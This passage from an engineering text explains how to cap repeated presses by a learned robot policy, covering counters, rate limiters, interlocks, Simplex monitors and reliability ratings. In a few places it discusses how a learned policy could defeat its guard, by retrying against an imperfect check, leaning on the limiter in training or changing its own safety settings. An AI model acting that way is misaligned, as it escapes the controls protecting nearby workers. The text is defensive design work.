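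Adding up energy also requires a working force sensor. If the sensor were stuck at zero, the total would leave out the presses, just as the Therac-25's display failed to show the dose. Counting presses requires only a reliable signal that each press happened, such as one from a switch at the end of the arm's travel.

An engineer can get some of the benefit of a dose limit by counting presses and assuming that each one delivered the largest dose the machine allows. If no press can exceed 140 newtons or 0.3 seconds, each press delivers at most 42 newton-seconds, and *n* presses deliver at most 42*n*. This bound holds only if something other than the suspect force sensor keeps the force below 140 newtons, such as a motor too weak to push harder. A working force sensor can then stop the arm earlier, but its failure can't raise the total above the bound.

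In this cell, the limiter should count how many times the arm has pressed the same clip without seating it. Adding up every press in a shift also wouldn't work, because the arm presses thousands of clips correctly, and those presses would use up any sensible allowance without touching anyone. A cap of three presses at 120 newtons would limit the impulse on a trapped hand to 108 newton-seconds, compared with 1,080 in a minute without a cap.

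### Repeated contact below the pain limit

Nobody can currently derive that cap of three from data on human tissue. The Mainz and Magdeburg teams both raised the load until it hurt, then stopped. Neither repeatedly applied the same painless force to see whether it eventually caused pain or injury, which an engineer would need to know about a press every two seconds.

In the Mainz study, ten people developed very small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, all from the second round of measurements onwards. Repetition could have caused them, but there were only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and each measurement had gone up to the pain threshold. Behrens and Pliske acknowledge that earlier research doesn't settle whether a series of brief impacts shifts the pain threshold. Their own pendulum tests used such a series, so any shift would be hidden in their results.

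The same stimulus also hurts more when it is repeated at short intervals, an effect called temporal summation. A force that was painless in a single test may therefore hurt when repeated. This effect doesn't show at what point tissue is injured, since pain and injury can each occur without the other.

Hand-arm vibration shows that repeated exposure can injure people even when each cycle is harmless, but it involves far faster movements over much longer periods, so its formula can't simply be applied to slow presses. It isn't known how much worse a hard press is than a light one for tissue already pressed many times, or how much the tissue recovers in the two seconds between presses. The draft ISO report permits unlimited contact below the pain limit, and these experiments don't show whether that is safe.

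Until someone tests this, basing the limit on the task is safer. If a properly aligned clip almost always seats within three presses, a fourth press gains little and may be landing on a hand.

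## How a repetition limit is computed

A limiter that caps presses at three per clip also needs rules for which presses to count together and when to reset the count to zero. Several standard algorithms provide these rules, and each guarantees something different.

In the earlier clip cell example, a hand is trapped and the policy requests a press every 2 seconds. The limiter allows or refuses each request.

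### Counting attempts at one event

The simplest limiter keeps a counter for each event, in this case each clip, and locks when the counter reaches the cap. Engineers call it a latched counter because it stays locked until a stated condition clears it.

```
on request to press this clip:
    if count < 3:  count = count + 1;  allow
    else:          refuse, and stay locked
when the clip is confirmed seated:
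    count = 0
```

The machine presses the trapped hand at 0, 2 and 4 seconds and then doesn't press it again, however long it stays trapped. But the counter doesn't limit the number of events. If the lock applies only to one clip, the policy can move to the next and press three more times, so it could press 60 times on a panel with 20 clips without seating any of them.

Power companies have long used this design in reclosers, which are automatic switches on overhead lines. Most faults on these lines are brief arcs, often from lightning, and ABB's *615 series ANSI Technical Manual* explains that a short interruption is enough to put them out. The recloser therefore opens the line, waits and closes it again. If the fault is permanent, such as a wire lying on the ground, every reclosing sends current through it again, so the recloser has to stop reclosing at some point.

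Engineers can set the controller described in Schneider Electric's *Automatic Reclose Sequence* to lock out after one to four trips. When set to four, it recloses the line up to three times, and after the fourth trip only a manual command can close it. US reclosers typically make two or three attempts within about 30 seconds, according to *Reclose Blocking Automated* from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's network simulator defaults to four trips, with waits of 0.5, 2 and 2 seconds between them, and a reset time of 15 seconds.

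The reset time is how long the line must stay free of faults before the count clears. On Schneider Electric's controller it can be from 3 to 180 seconds, and the timer goes back to zero if the fault returns. A trip before the timer runs out counts as the next one in the same sequence.

If a fault returns just after the timer runs out, the recloser counts it as new. With a reset time of 15 seconds and a branch touching the line every 20 seconds, the recloser would operate about 180 times an hour without ever locking out. ABB describes a similar case, a tree that keeps causing short circuits through a stormy night, and warns that this can easily damage the circuit breaker. Its relay therefore has a second counter, which locks out after too many reclosures in a set time. ABB's *REL 301*, a manual for another relay, gives an example limit of 15 operations in 30 minutes. The branch would reach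 that limit in about five minutes.

The right cap also depends on what surrounds the machine. On 7 February 2009, failed electricity equipment caused five of the 11 major bushfires that began in the Australian state of Victoria. One of the five killed 119 people, according to Teague's *Electricity-caused fire*, a chapter of the royal commission's report. While the state replaced its ageing lines, the commission wanted reclosing disabled on all single-wire rural lines for the six riskiest weeks of each fire season, and limited to one attempt on 22-kilovolt lines on days of total fire ban, according to BNHCRC's *Recommendation 32*. Single-wire lines, which got the stricter rule, are also harder to protect because a faulty one stays live for longer. In the United States, Holy Cross Energy's *Fire Safety Settings* also cut reclosing to one attempt or none when the fire risk is high.

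A clip cell could do the same. Three presses may be reasonable while a scanner shows that the cell is empty, and one or none when someone is inside.

### Counting over a period

A fixed window counts presses in each minute of the clock and starts again from zero when the next minute begins.

```
on request:
    if a new minute has begun:  count = 0
    if count < 10:              count = count + 1;  allow
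    else:                       refuse
```

This limiter needs to store very little, but it has the well-known flaw that a cap of *N* presses per fixed window allows up to 2*N* in a period of the same length that crosses a window boundary. Under a limit of ten a minute, if the hand gets trapped 40 seconds into a minute, the arm presses it ten times between 40 and 58 seconds. The count then clears, and the arm presses ten more times between 60 and 78 seconds, for a total of 20 presses in 38 seconds.

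A sliding window fixes this by storing the time of each recent press.

```
on request:
    forget any press 60 s old or older
    if fewer than 10 remain:  store the time;  allow
    else:                     refuse
```

Now no 60-second period can contain more than ten presses, whenever it starts. This enforces the limit *N*(*t*, *W*) ≤ *N*max exactly. It doesn't control spacing, so the hand still receives ten presses in the first 18 seconds, has a pause until the 60th second, and then receives ten more. It also doesn't limit the total, which can reach 600 in an hour.

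A minimum gap controls the spacing directly.

```
on request:
    if at least 6 s since the last press:  store the time;  allow
    else:                                  refuse
```

The machine again presses the hand ten times a minute, but the presses are 6 seconds apart, which gives the worker time to pull free or a colleague time to reach the stop button. But the gap also delays every retry, including the many that would have seated a clip harmlessly.

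Large motors often have both a limit on the number of starts and a minimum wait before restarting. Engineers call this protection ANSI 66, after its number in a US standard list of device functions. Schneider Electric's *What is the definition of ANSI 66* lists a maximum number of starts per hour or other period, a maximum number of consecutive hot or cold starts, and a waiting time after a shutdown.

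The instruction manual *M60 Motor Protection System* shows one way to build such a limit. The relay's settings screen shows a limit of three starts in 60 minutes, which an engineer can set anywhere from 1 to 16 starts in 1 to 300 minutes. Each start opens a new interval in which the relay limits the number of starts, so the interval is closer to a sliding window than a fixed one. A separate setting requires a minimum time between starts, shown as 20 minutes and adjustable from 0 to 300. A 20-minute gap already prevents the motor from starting more than three times in any hour, so the three-start limit matters only if the engineer shortens the gap. Three starts an hour could still be too many for the motor in the earlier example, which overheats on a third quick start.

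Hospitals use a minimum gap on patient-controlled pain pumps, which give a dose of an opioid when the patient presses a button. The pump then ignores further presses for a lockout interval. Auckland DHB's *Pain Patient Controlled Intravenous Analgesia* (2022) gives a usual interval of five minutes, and UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)* gives 10 minutes for the common starting doses. An article in The Hospitalist gives a typical range of six to 15 minutes and explains that the drug needs this time to reach its peak effect. A patient who could take another dose sooner would decide before feeling the full effect of the last one. For the same reason, the gap in the clip cell should be at least long enough for a sensor to confirm whether the last press worked.

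A minimum gap between doses still allows unlimited doses over a long enough time, so hospitals also cap the total. The order sheet in Loyola University Chicago's *Guidelines for Adult Patients Intravenous PCA Orders* allows morphine doses of 1 to 3 milligrams, a lockout of 8 to 15 minutes, and a four-hour limit of 30 to 70 milligrams. With only the lockout, a patient who took 3 milligrams every 8 minutes would receive 90 milligrams in four hours. A 70-milligram limit stops the doses after the 23rd, about three hours in. A patient who took 1 milligram every 15 minutes would receive only 16 milligrams in four hours and would not reach even the 30-milligram limit.

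### Allowances that refill and totals that fade

A token bucket, which network engineers use to limit data traffic, permits a short burst followed by a slower steady rate. Each press uses one token. The bucket holds up to three tokens, and a timer adds one every 20 seconds unless the bucket is full.

```
every 20 s:
    tokens = min(3, tokens + 1)
on request:
    if tokens >= 1:  tokens = tokens - 1;  allow
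    else:            refuse
```

If the timer adds a token 5 seconds after the first press, the hand presses at 0, 2, 4, 6, 26 and 46 seconds. These six presses are the most this bucket can allow in a minute. A bucket of size *B* that gains a token every *T* seconds allows at most *B* + *W*/*T* presses in any period *W* that is a multiple of *T*. For the bucket in this example, the limit over an hour is 3 + 180 = 183 presses.

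A sliding window of six presses a minute would have allowed 360 presses in the same hour, so the bucket is stricter over long periods, although both have the same one-minute maximum. But 183 presses on a hand is still far too many, and engineers can miss this if they test the cell for only a minute.

The decaying sum gives old presses less weight than recent ones. At each press, the limiter updates a running total *D*:

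*D* ← *D*·e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*) + *d*

Here Δ*t* is the time since the last press, *d* is the amount the new press adds, and *τ* is the time the old total takes to shrink to about 37% of its value. For example, *τ* could be 10 seconds, *d* could be 1 and the threshold could be 3.

```
on request:
    D = D * exp(-(now - last) / 10);  last = now
    if D + 1 <= 3:  D = D + 1;  allow
    else:           refuse
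```

When presses are 2 seconds apart, the total *D* is multiplied by 0.819 between presses. *D* is 1 after the first press, 1.82 after the second and 2.49 after the third. A fourth would bring it to 3.04, so the limiter trips and blocks that press. If the program instead updates *D* after each press, the fourth press lands on the hand before the limiter trips.

A limiter that trips on the fourth press still allows more than three presses in all, because the total keeps falling. Two seconds after the refusal, the total is down to 1.67 and the limiter allows another press. From then on, the arm presses roughly every 4 seconds for as long as the hand stays there.

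These are the largest numbers of presses that the algorithms would allow on a single clip if the policy requested one every 2 seconds:

| Algorithm | Setting | Any one minute | Any one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter | none | 30 | 1,800 |
| Latched counter | 3 per clip | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed window | 10 per clock minute | 20 | 610 |
| Sliding window | 10 in any 60 s | 10 | 600 |
| Minimum gap | 6 s | 10 | 600 |
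| Token bucket | 3 tokens, one added every 20 s | 6 | 183 |
| Decaying sum | *τ* = 10 s, threshold 3 | 16 | about 840 |

An engineer could make any of the time-based limits stricter by changing its settings, but none of them would stop the arm permanently. The latched counter is the best choice when a hand is trapped. A sliding window over the whole cell would be a sensible second limit, to catch a policy that uses up its three attempts on one clip after another.

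The decaying sum is more useful when the harm fades over time. The motor relay's temperature estimate in the previous section is a decaying sum in continuous form, with *τ* equal to *RC*. For the metal bracket, *τ* is infinite and the sum becomes Miner's running total. The decaying sum can also weight presses by severity. If a hard press adds 1 and a light press adds one-ninth, in proportion to their energies, the sum for light presses every 2 seconds levels off at about 0.6 and never trips the limiter. To use the decaying sum to protect a hand, though, an engineer would have to choose *τ* without knowing how fast squeezed tissue recovers.

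Engineers can slow the repetition further by using a lower threshold for re-arming than for tripping. Internet routers do this with routes that "flap", which are paths to blocks of addresses that can vanish and return many times an hour. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) set out the standard method, in which the router adds a penalty for each change and lets the penalty fade. By default, the routers in Extreme Networks' *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening* stop using a route when its penalty exceeds 2,000 and resume using it when the penalty falls below 750, with a half-life of 15 minutes. If each withdrawal adds 1,000, three in quick succession bring the penalty to nearly 3,000, and the route stays out of use for almost 30 minutes, or two half-lives.

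If the clip cell's limiter locked when it refused a press and re-armed only when *D* fell below 0.75, the arm would make three presses, wait about 14 seconds and repeat, averaging about ten presses a minute instead of 14. A lower re-arm threshold is worth having, but it doesn't free the hand.

### What counts as one action

The same algorithm with the same cap can produce different limits, depending on which events it counts. For example, in a table of default settings from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, Cisco's routers add 1,000 to a route's penalty when it disappears and nothing when it returns, while Juniper's add 1,000 each time. The threshold for suppressing a route is 2,000 on Cisco's routers and 3,000 on Juniper's. If the changes come quickly, Juniper's routers still suppress the route sooner, when it returns for the second time. Cisco's suppress it when it disappears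 for the third time.

For a machine, the engineer must first decide whether to count commands or movements. The counters in ABB's relay go up by one at the start of each reclose command. This method is simple and counts every attempt, but a command that stays on for a minute still counts as one. A limiter that counts commands therefore needs a separate limit on duration, such as the 0.3 seconds in the clip cell.

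The switch that registers a press should be at the retracted end of the stroke, where the arm passes it at the start of every press. If the switch is at the far end, where the clip seats, a hand in the way will stop the arm before it reaches the switch, and the limiter will miss the very presses it is meant to count.

Some actions cause harm without an obvious start. For example, a motor that slows down under load draws a heavy current when it speeds up again, even though it never stopped. Schneider Electric allows engineers to count this reacceleration as a start.

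The limiter also needs a rule for requests it refuses. UCSF defines the pain pump's lockout as running from the last dose successfully delivered, so a patient in pain who presses the button during the lockout doesn't prolong it. The refused presses are still worth recording. A patient who keeps pressing may need a larger dose, and The Hospitalist advises doctors to look at how many presses were refused. In the clip cell, the limiter should likewise leave refused requests out of the count but log them, because a run of them may be the first sign that the policy is stuck.

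### What re-arms the limiter

The re-arm condition determines whether a cap limits repeated actions or only pauses them. The four common re-arm conditions are elapsed time, release of the command, a change in the physical state of the machine or its work, and a reset by a person.

Basing the limit on elapsed time suits harms that fade by themselves, such as heat in a motor or a drug in the blood. It is a poor choice for a trapped hand, because waiting doesn't free it.

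Mechanical power presses, which stamp metal between dies and can amputate fingers, traditionally require the operator to release all the controls before another stroke can begin. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calls this feature antirepeat. OSHA's *Press Definitions* adds that it limits the press to a single stroke if the operator keeps the controls held down. OSHA's regulation, *Mechanical power presses*, requires antirepeat on presses that the operator works with two hand controls. If a stroke on one of these presses is interrupted, the operators must also release every hand control before it can resume. The employer must test the antirepeat feature at least once a week, unless the press has a control system and brake monitor that meet the regulation's stricter rules.

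Even a required antirepeat feature can fail. OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010) describes a 60-ton press that the agency's Omaha office investigated. A worker reached in to clear jammed material, and the press made a second, unintended stroke that cut off three of his fingers. The press had double-cycled four days earlier without hurting anyone. Maintenance staff had blamed a faulty timer, replaced it and put the press back into use. After the injury, the manufacturer's electrician found that the employer had wired a presence sensor incorrectly because the diagram supplied with it was wrong. OSHA concluded that the control system should have detected the fault and prevented the next stroke. Barto (1980), replying to a manufacturer on OSHA's behalf, had already advised that an electromechanical single-stroke device should block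 the next stroke if the device itself fails.

Antirepeat would not block any presses in the clip cell, even if it worked perfectly. It was designed for a person who might hold a button down too long. Having to release both buttons and press them again means that person makes a fresh decision each time. The policy ends its command after every press and issues a new one 2 seconds later, so antirepeat would allow all 30 presses a minute. The regulation might not cover the clip cell anyway, since it excludes riveting machines and similar machines that apply fasteners.

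OSHA has stricter rules for presses that start a stroke automatically when the operator's hands leave a light curtain. These presses are closer to a learned controller than button-operated ones are, because a sensor reading triggers the forceful action. The control system may make only one stroke per initiation command. If the press makes no stroke within a set time, at most 30 seconds, a timer switches off the automatic mode, and the operator has to reset it deliberately. Setting the timer above 15 seconds requires a special tool that only authorised people can get. Permission to act automatically therefore expires when the normal work cycle stops, which would also be a sensible rule for a robot waiting beside a jammed panel.

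A physical change is a stronger reset condition than elapsed time because it can show that the cause of the repetition has gone. The recloser's reset timer combines the two, since it runs only while the line is free of faults. In the clip cell, the count could clear when a sensor detects that the clip is seated. The sensor should be separate from the camera that feeds the policy, or one misread image could both trigger the press and clear the count. The sensor's reading should also stay steady for a second or so before the count clears, because a flickering signal would clear it repeatedly.

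If the clip never seats, the limiter stays locked until a person intervenes. GE Multilin's *Control Elements*, a chapter on a relay for power lines, lists three ways to end a lockout: an operator's reset command, closing the breaker manually, or closing it and having it stay closed for a preset time. The last is the most cautious because the lockout ends only after the line has been shown to be healthy. In the clip cell, the equivalent would be for a technician to clear the jam and seat the clip manually, and for the limiter to unlock only after the sensor detects that the clip is seated. A reset button alone would let someone clear the count with the hand still in place.

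### Restarts and shared actuators

A counter held in ordinary memory resets to zero when the power fails or the program restarts. If the clip cell's limiter took 30 seconds to restart and crashed after every third press, the hand would make about six presses a minute despite a cap of three. People also restart machines on purpose, often because it is the quickest way to clear an alarm.

One remedy is to write the count to permanent memory before allowing each press. If the power fails between the write and the press, the stored count is one too high, which is safer than one too low. A simpler remedy is for the machine to start up locked, or with an empty bucket, and require the usual re-arm condition. OSHA applies the same principle to power presses, whose motors must not restart after a power failure until someone presses the start button.

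Another weakness of time-based limits is that they depend on a clock. If a correction moves the time forward by an hour, every sliding window empties and every gap appears to have passed. The limiter should therefore use a timer that only counts up from start-up and ignores changes to the date and time.

Operators can reset or disable the counters in ABB's relay over its communication link, which is convenient for maintenance records. A limiter in a robot cell shouldn't accept either command from the computer that runs the policy, because the limiter is there to restrain that policy.

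Several sources of commands often share one actuator. In the clip cell, these might be the policy, a programmed recovery routine that retries a failed press, and a technician's remote control. If each has its own cap of three, the hand can press nine times. A single counter at the actuator, through which every command passes, keeps the total at three. The counter must check and update the count in one indivisible step, or two sources could both read a count of two at the same moment and both press.

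Pain pumps show how this works with a dose. An opioid can reach the patient through doses the patient requests, a continuous flow, and extra doses from a nurse. UCSF's hourly limit covers all three together. With a 10-minute lockout, the patient can get six doses in just under an hour, and the common starting limits turn out to equal those six doses plus the largest single dose from a nurse:

| Drug | Patient's dose | Six doses | Largest nurse's dose | Hourly limit |
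|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | 1 mg | 6 mg | 4 mg | 10 mg |
| Hydromorphone | 0.2 mg | 1.2 mg | 1 mg | 2.2 mg |
| Fentanyl | 10 mcg | 60 mcg | 40 mcg | 100 mcg |

The sums match the hourly limits exactly for all three drugs, though UCSF doesn't say it derived the limits this way. The limits include no allowance for a continuous flow, which UCSF advises against when first programming the pump. If someone added one, the hourly limit would reduce the amount available for the other doses, whereas separate limits for each source would let the total rise.

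People and automatic functions can also issue commands at the same time, as the pilots and MCAS did. A recloser needs a rule for when a worker closes the breaker by hand during an automatic sequence. ABB provides one setting that sends the relay straight to lockout and another that treats the manual closing as the completion of that attempt. GE Multilin's relay can also block automatic reclosing for a set time after a manual closing, so that it doesn't reclose onto a fault the worker has just discovered. Both designs can handle a manual command without giving the automatic function a fresh set of attempts, whereas the pilots' trim switch on the original 737 MAX gave MCAS a fresh set.

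## The interlock that enforces the limit

A limiter protects people only if it stops the motor from carrying out a refused command. In the clip cell, a press command passes through several devices between the policy and the arm, and an engineer could put the limiter in any of them. The faults that can defeat the limiter depend on which device it is in.

### From the policy to the motor

The policy runs on a computer with a graphics processor and sends target positions to the ordinary controller, which calculates the joint torques. The power stage turns those torques into motor current. A separate computer, the safety controller, checks itself for faults, reads the arm's sensors and can switch off the power stage.

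The limiter gives the weakest protection when it runs on the policy's own computer, though that is the easiest place to put it because the computer already tracks which clip the arm is working on. A crash can stop the limiter and leave the last command in effect, and an engineer who installs a retrained policy can omit the limiter by mistake.

Many robots already enforce limits in the ordinary controller. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a page of documentation for robot control software, gives the example of a joint limited to 30 newtons. If a program commands more, the software cuts the command to 30. It also lowers the permitted speed as the joint nears the end of its travel. These are both magnitude limits. A counter added to the controller would cover every source of commands in the cell, since all commands pass through it. It would not help if the controller itself had a bug that repeated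 the press, or if a technician plugged a laptop directly into the power stage.

A safety controller is harder to defeat because it doesn't depend on either program. *Safety-rated Monitoring Function*, from the robot maker Doosan Robotics, lists 11 safety functions, including limits on joint speed, tool force, momentum and mechanical power. Each one stops the robot when a reading passes its threshold, but none counts repetitions, so the clip cell's engineer would have to program the counter. The interlock could still fail because of a stuck sensor, a wrong setting or a broken connection to the power stage. The motor is usually wired to run only while the safety controller sends a steady signal, so a cut cable stops the arm.

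The power stage is the last place where anything electrical can block a press. It's the best place to cut power, but it receives no information about which clip the arm is pressing, so it's poorly suited to counting presses. Many industrial drives have a "safe torque off" input, which stops them from producing torque whatever the controller commands. Older designs use a contactor, a heavy relay. Its contacts can weld shut, so engineers often put two in series. Neither method removes energy already stored in a spring, a raised weight or a cylinder of compressed air.

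For the clip cell, then, the safety controller should keep the count and the power stage should carry out the refusal.

### A separate sensor, clock and way to cut power

The Therac-25 and MCAS both acted on wrong readings, and a limiter that shares the policy's camera would share its blind spots too. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any such check can do. Suppose two situations need opposite decisions, and call the difference between the sensor readings they produce *δ*, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then

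*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

where *α* is the risk of allowing a harmful action and *β* is the share of harmless actions that the check may refuse. If the panel hides the hand, the camera image is the same with a hand as with a crooked clip, so *δ* is 0. A check that allows 90% of the presses on crooked clips must then also allow at least 90% of the presses on the hand. Better software can't change this, but a second sensor can, by raising *δ*. A repetition limit gets round the problem by giving up some usefulness: it refuses the fourth press in both situations.

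The limiter needs its own clock because it also has to end each press after 0.3 seconds. If it took the time from the policy's computer and that computer froze in the middle of a press, the 0.3 seconds would never run out.

The interlock also needs a way to cut power that nothing can bypass. Wan and colleagues' main theorem requires that the policy have no other channel to the actuator. They also show how repeated attempts can defeat a check that looks reliable. If a check wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50.

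Suppose the engineer adds a hand detector to the clip cell, and it misses a trapped hand 5% of the time. At 30 requests a minute, the chance that it lets at least one press through within a minute is about 79% if the misses are independent. If the detector makes the same mistake on every identical image, the chance stays at 5%, but the engineer can't count on that. The press counter doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't count refused requests. The hand detector therefore needs its own lock, so that a single detection stops the cell until someone has checked it.

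If the check fixes the list of allowed actions before the policy proposes any, and the list contains no harmful action, retrying gains nothing. Wan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the bound on harm stays the same even if someone replaces the policy with a hostile one. Their paper is a draft, and the proof assumes that engineers have separately shown the machine's fallback to be safe. A counter partly meets these conditions, because the count determines whether another press is allowed before the policy proposes one. The main remaining risk is a wrong count.

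### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known way to put a trusted program in charge of an untrusted one is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the machine. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that engineers certify the monitor and the simple controller beforehand, while the complex controller can stay uncertified. The simple controller may do very little. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot and performs a set roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

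Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built an interlock around a neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. The network runs under Linux in one isolated part of a chip. Trusted software in a second part reads the sensors and drives the motor. The network can only write a number to a shared mailbox, and the trusted software may use or ignore that number.

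Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checks that fresh numbers are arriving and computes an instability index

*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

where *x* lists the two angles and their speeds, and *P* is a fixed matrix. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which, by the engineers' estimate, the simple controller can recover. When *V* reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and it keeps control until *V* falls below 0.1. In one test a push sent the pole towards a fall under the network's control. The monitor switched over, the simple controller steadied the pole, and the network resumed.

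The slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A single bad command could, in principle, carry the pole past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step that would prevent this because computing limits were tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments, but they advise other designers to consider including the step.

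A Simplex monitor of this kind wouldn't stop the clip cell from pressing a trapped hand. Like a policy without memory, it checks only the present state, which is the same at the thirtieth press as at the first. The engineer has to add the press count to the state, so that the policy may press only while *V* < 1 and the count is below 3.

Returning control to the policy needs the same care. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, and adds a way to hand control back. An automatic return makes the machine more productive, but it is also a re-arm condition, because the policy can press again once the arm has retracted and become stable. In the clip cell, control should return only when the count clears.

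Simplex also limits performance, because the complex controller can run only in states from which the simple one could recover safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to widen that region by switching among several simple controllers. In experiments on a real mobile robot with injected faults, this kept the robot safe while a policy trained by imitation followed a path. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that engineers still accept the lower performance because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

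### How often the interlock itself fails

Engineers rate a protection by how often it has a dangerous failure, one that would let the harmful action through. The general standard for electronic protections, IEC 61508, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Machine builders also use the performance levels (PLs) of ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. For protections that act often, both scales use the hourly rate of dangerous failures. For protections that rarely act, the SIL depends instead on the average probability that they fail when needed.

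| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | Probability of failure on demand, for the same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | none |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b or c | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Doosan Robotics gives its tool-force limit a dangerous failure rate of 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 590 years of continuous use, and rates it PL d and SIL 2. SIL 3 is the highest level used for machinery, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*.

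The dangerous failures that matter most are the hidden ones. If the clip cell's power relay sticks closed, the cell works normally, and nobody finds out until the limiter has to act or someone tests it. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate *λ* of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests the limiter once a year, so that the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is

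PFD = *λT*/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

or about 1 in 230. That is within the SIL 2 band. If the limiter has to prevent harm once every two years, the expected rate of harmful events is 0.5 × 4.4 × 10⁻³, about 2.2 × 10⁻³ a year, or one in some 460 years.

### When the limiter has to act often

Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate works only when demands are rare. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a single protection that also covers frequent demands:

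*H* = *λ*(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

where *H* is the rate of harmful events and *D* is the demand rate. With *λ* converted to 8.8 × 10⁻³ failures a year, the two calculations separate quickly:

| Demands on the limiter | Harmful events a year, PFD × *D* | Harmful events a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 0.0022 | 0.0019 |
| One a year | 0.0044 | 0.0034 |
| One a month | 0.053 | 0.0087 |
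| One a day | 1.6 | 0.0088 |

With daily demands, harm follows almost immediately after the limiter first fails, so harmful events are about as frequent as failures, at one every 114 years. King's formula assumes that the first accident reveals the fault and that someone repairs it. The figure of 1.6 would be right only if nobody noticed the fault and the cell kept harming people every day until the next annual test.

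A policy that triggers the limiter every day, perhaps because it learned to rely on the limiter during training, therefore raises the rate of harm about fourfold compared with one demand every two years. The same limiter also gets a different rating, because IEC 61508 treats anything over one demand a year as high demand. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* places machinery in the high-demand and continuous classes. Judged by its hourly rate of 10⁻⁶, the limiter is only SIL 1.

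More frequent testing doesn't recover the loss. A monthly test would cut the rate of harmful events to about a twelfth if demands came once every two years, but it would change almost nothing if they came daily, because the next demand would come long before the next test. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, worked through a pressure-relief system on a gas flare and found that, at 20 demands a year, the PFD method would require a test about every 10 days. They consider this schedule unrealistic and think the tests would probably wear out the equipment.

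*Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the once-a-year distinction somewhat arbitrary. Frequent demands don't always require a better device. In King's case study, a protection system on a gas plant faced 22 demands a year. The low-demand method gave a requirement of SIL 2, but the correct method gave only SIL 1, because the harm can't happen more often than the protection fails.

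A more important objection is that each successful demand also tests the limiter. Most of the clip cell's refusals would involve a crooked clip, not a hand. If the limiter fails, the first sign will probably be a fourth press on a crooked clip, which hurts nobody and gives the engineer a chance to repair the fault. Frequent refusals could therefore make the cell safer than it appears in the table, but only if a separate device detects the fourth press and stops the machine. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend crediting successful responses as tests, and say that the industry still needs guidance on how to do it.

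Engineers should base the reliability claim on the hourly failure rate if it must remain valid after retraining. A claim based on the PFD depends on the demand rate, which a new policy can change. The hourly rate gives an upper bound of 8.8 × 10⁻³ harmful events a year for any policy, provided that someone repairs the limiter after its first failure.

### Faults that defeat two channels at once

According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the process industry standard IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 protection that is called on frequently to keep working after one hardware fault. That usually means two channels, each able to cut the power on its own.

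A second channel helps much less when some failures disable both channels. If the clip cell's two channels each had the failure rate above, failed independently and were tested yearly, the average probability that both had failed would be (*λT*)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times lower than for one channel. If 5% of failures had a cause that disabled both, those alone would contribute 0.05 × 4.4 × 10⁻³, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, only 18 times lower than for one channel, and shared causes would account for nine-tenths of it. King treated the three voting pressure sensors in his gas plant as a single channel for this reason.

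Shared causes in the clip cell could include metal dust that jams two switches of the same model, a voltage surge, or a technician who adjusts both channels wrongly on the same afternoon. Using different counting methods helps more than adding copies of the same one. One channel could count with a switch at the retracted end of the stroke, and the other could count peaks in the motor current. Separate chips also help. The two halves of the pole-balancing system share one chip, so a fault in it could stop both the network and its guard. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that moves the monitor and the simple controller to a separate chip.

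The formulas above cover only random hardware failures, so design errors need separate treatment. A limiter with the wrong reset rule will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the error arise, however reliable its relays are. MCAS, for example, re-armed as Boeing had designed it to. Two copies of the same program will fail together because they share the same error.

### The EU rule on learning and safety settings

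A learning machine could also weaken its limiter by changing the settings. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. These requirements are due to apply from January 2027.

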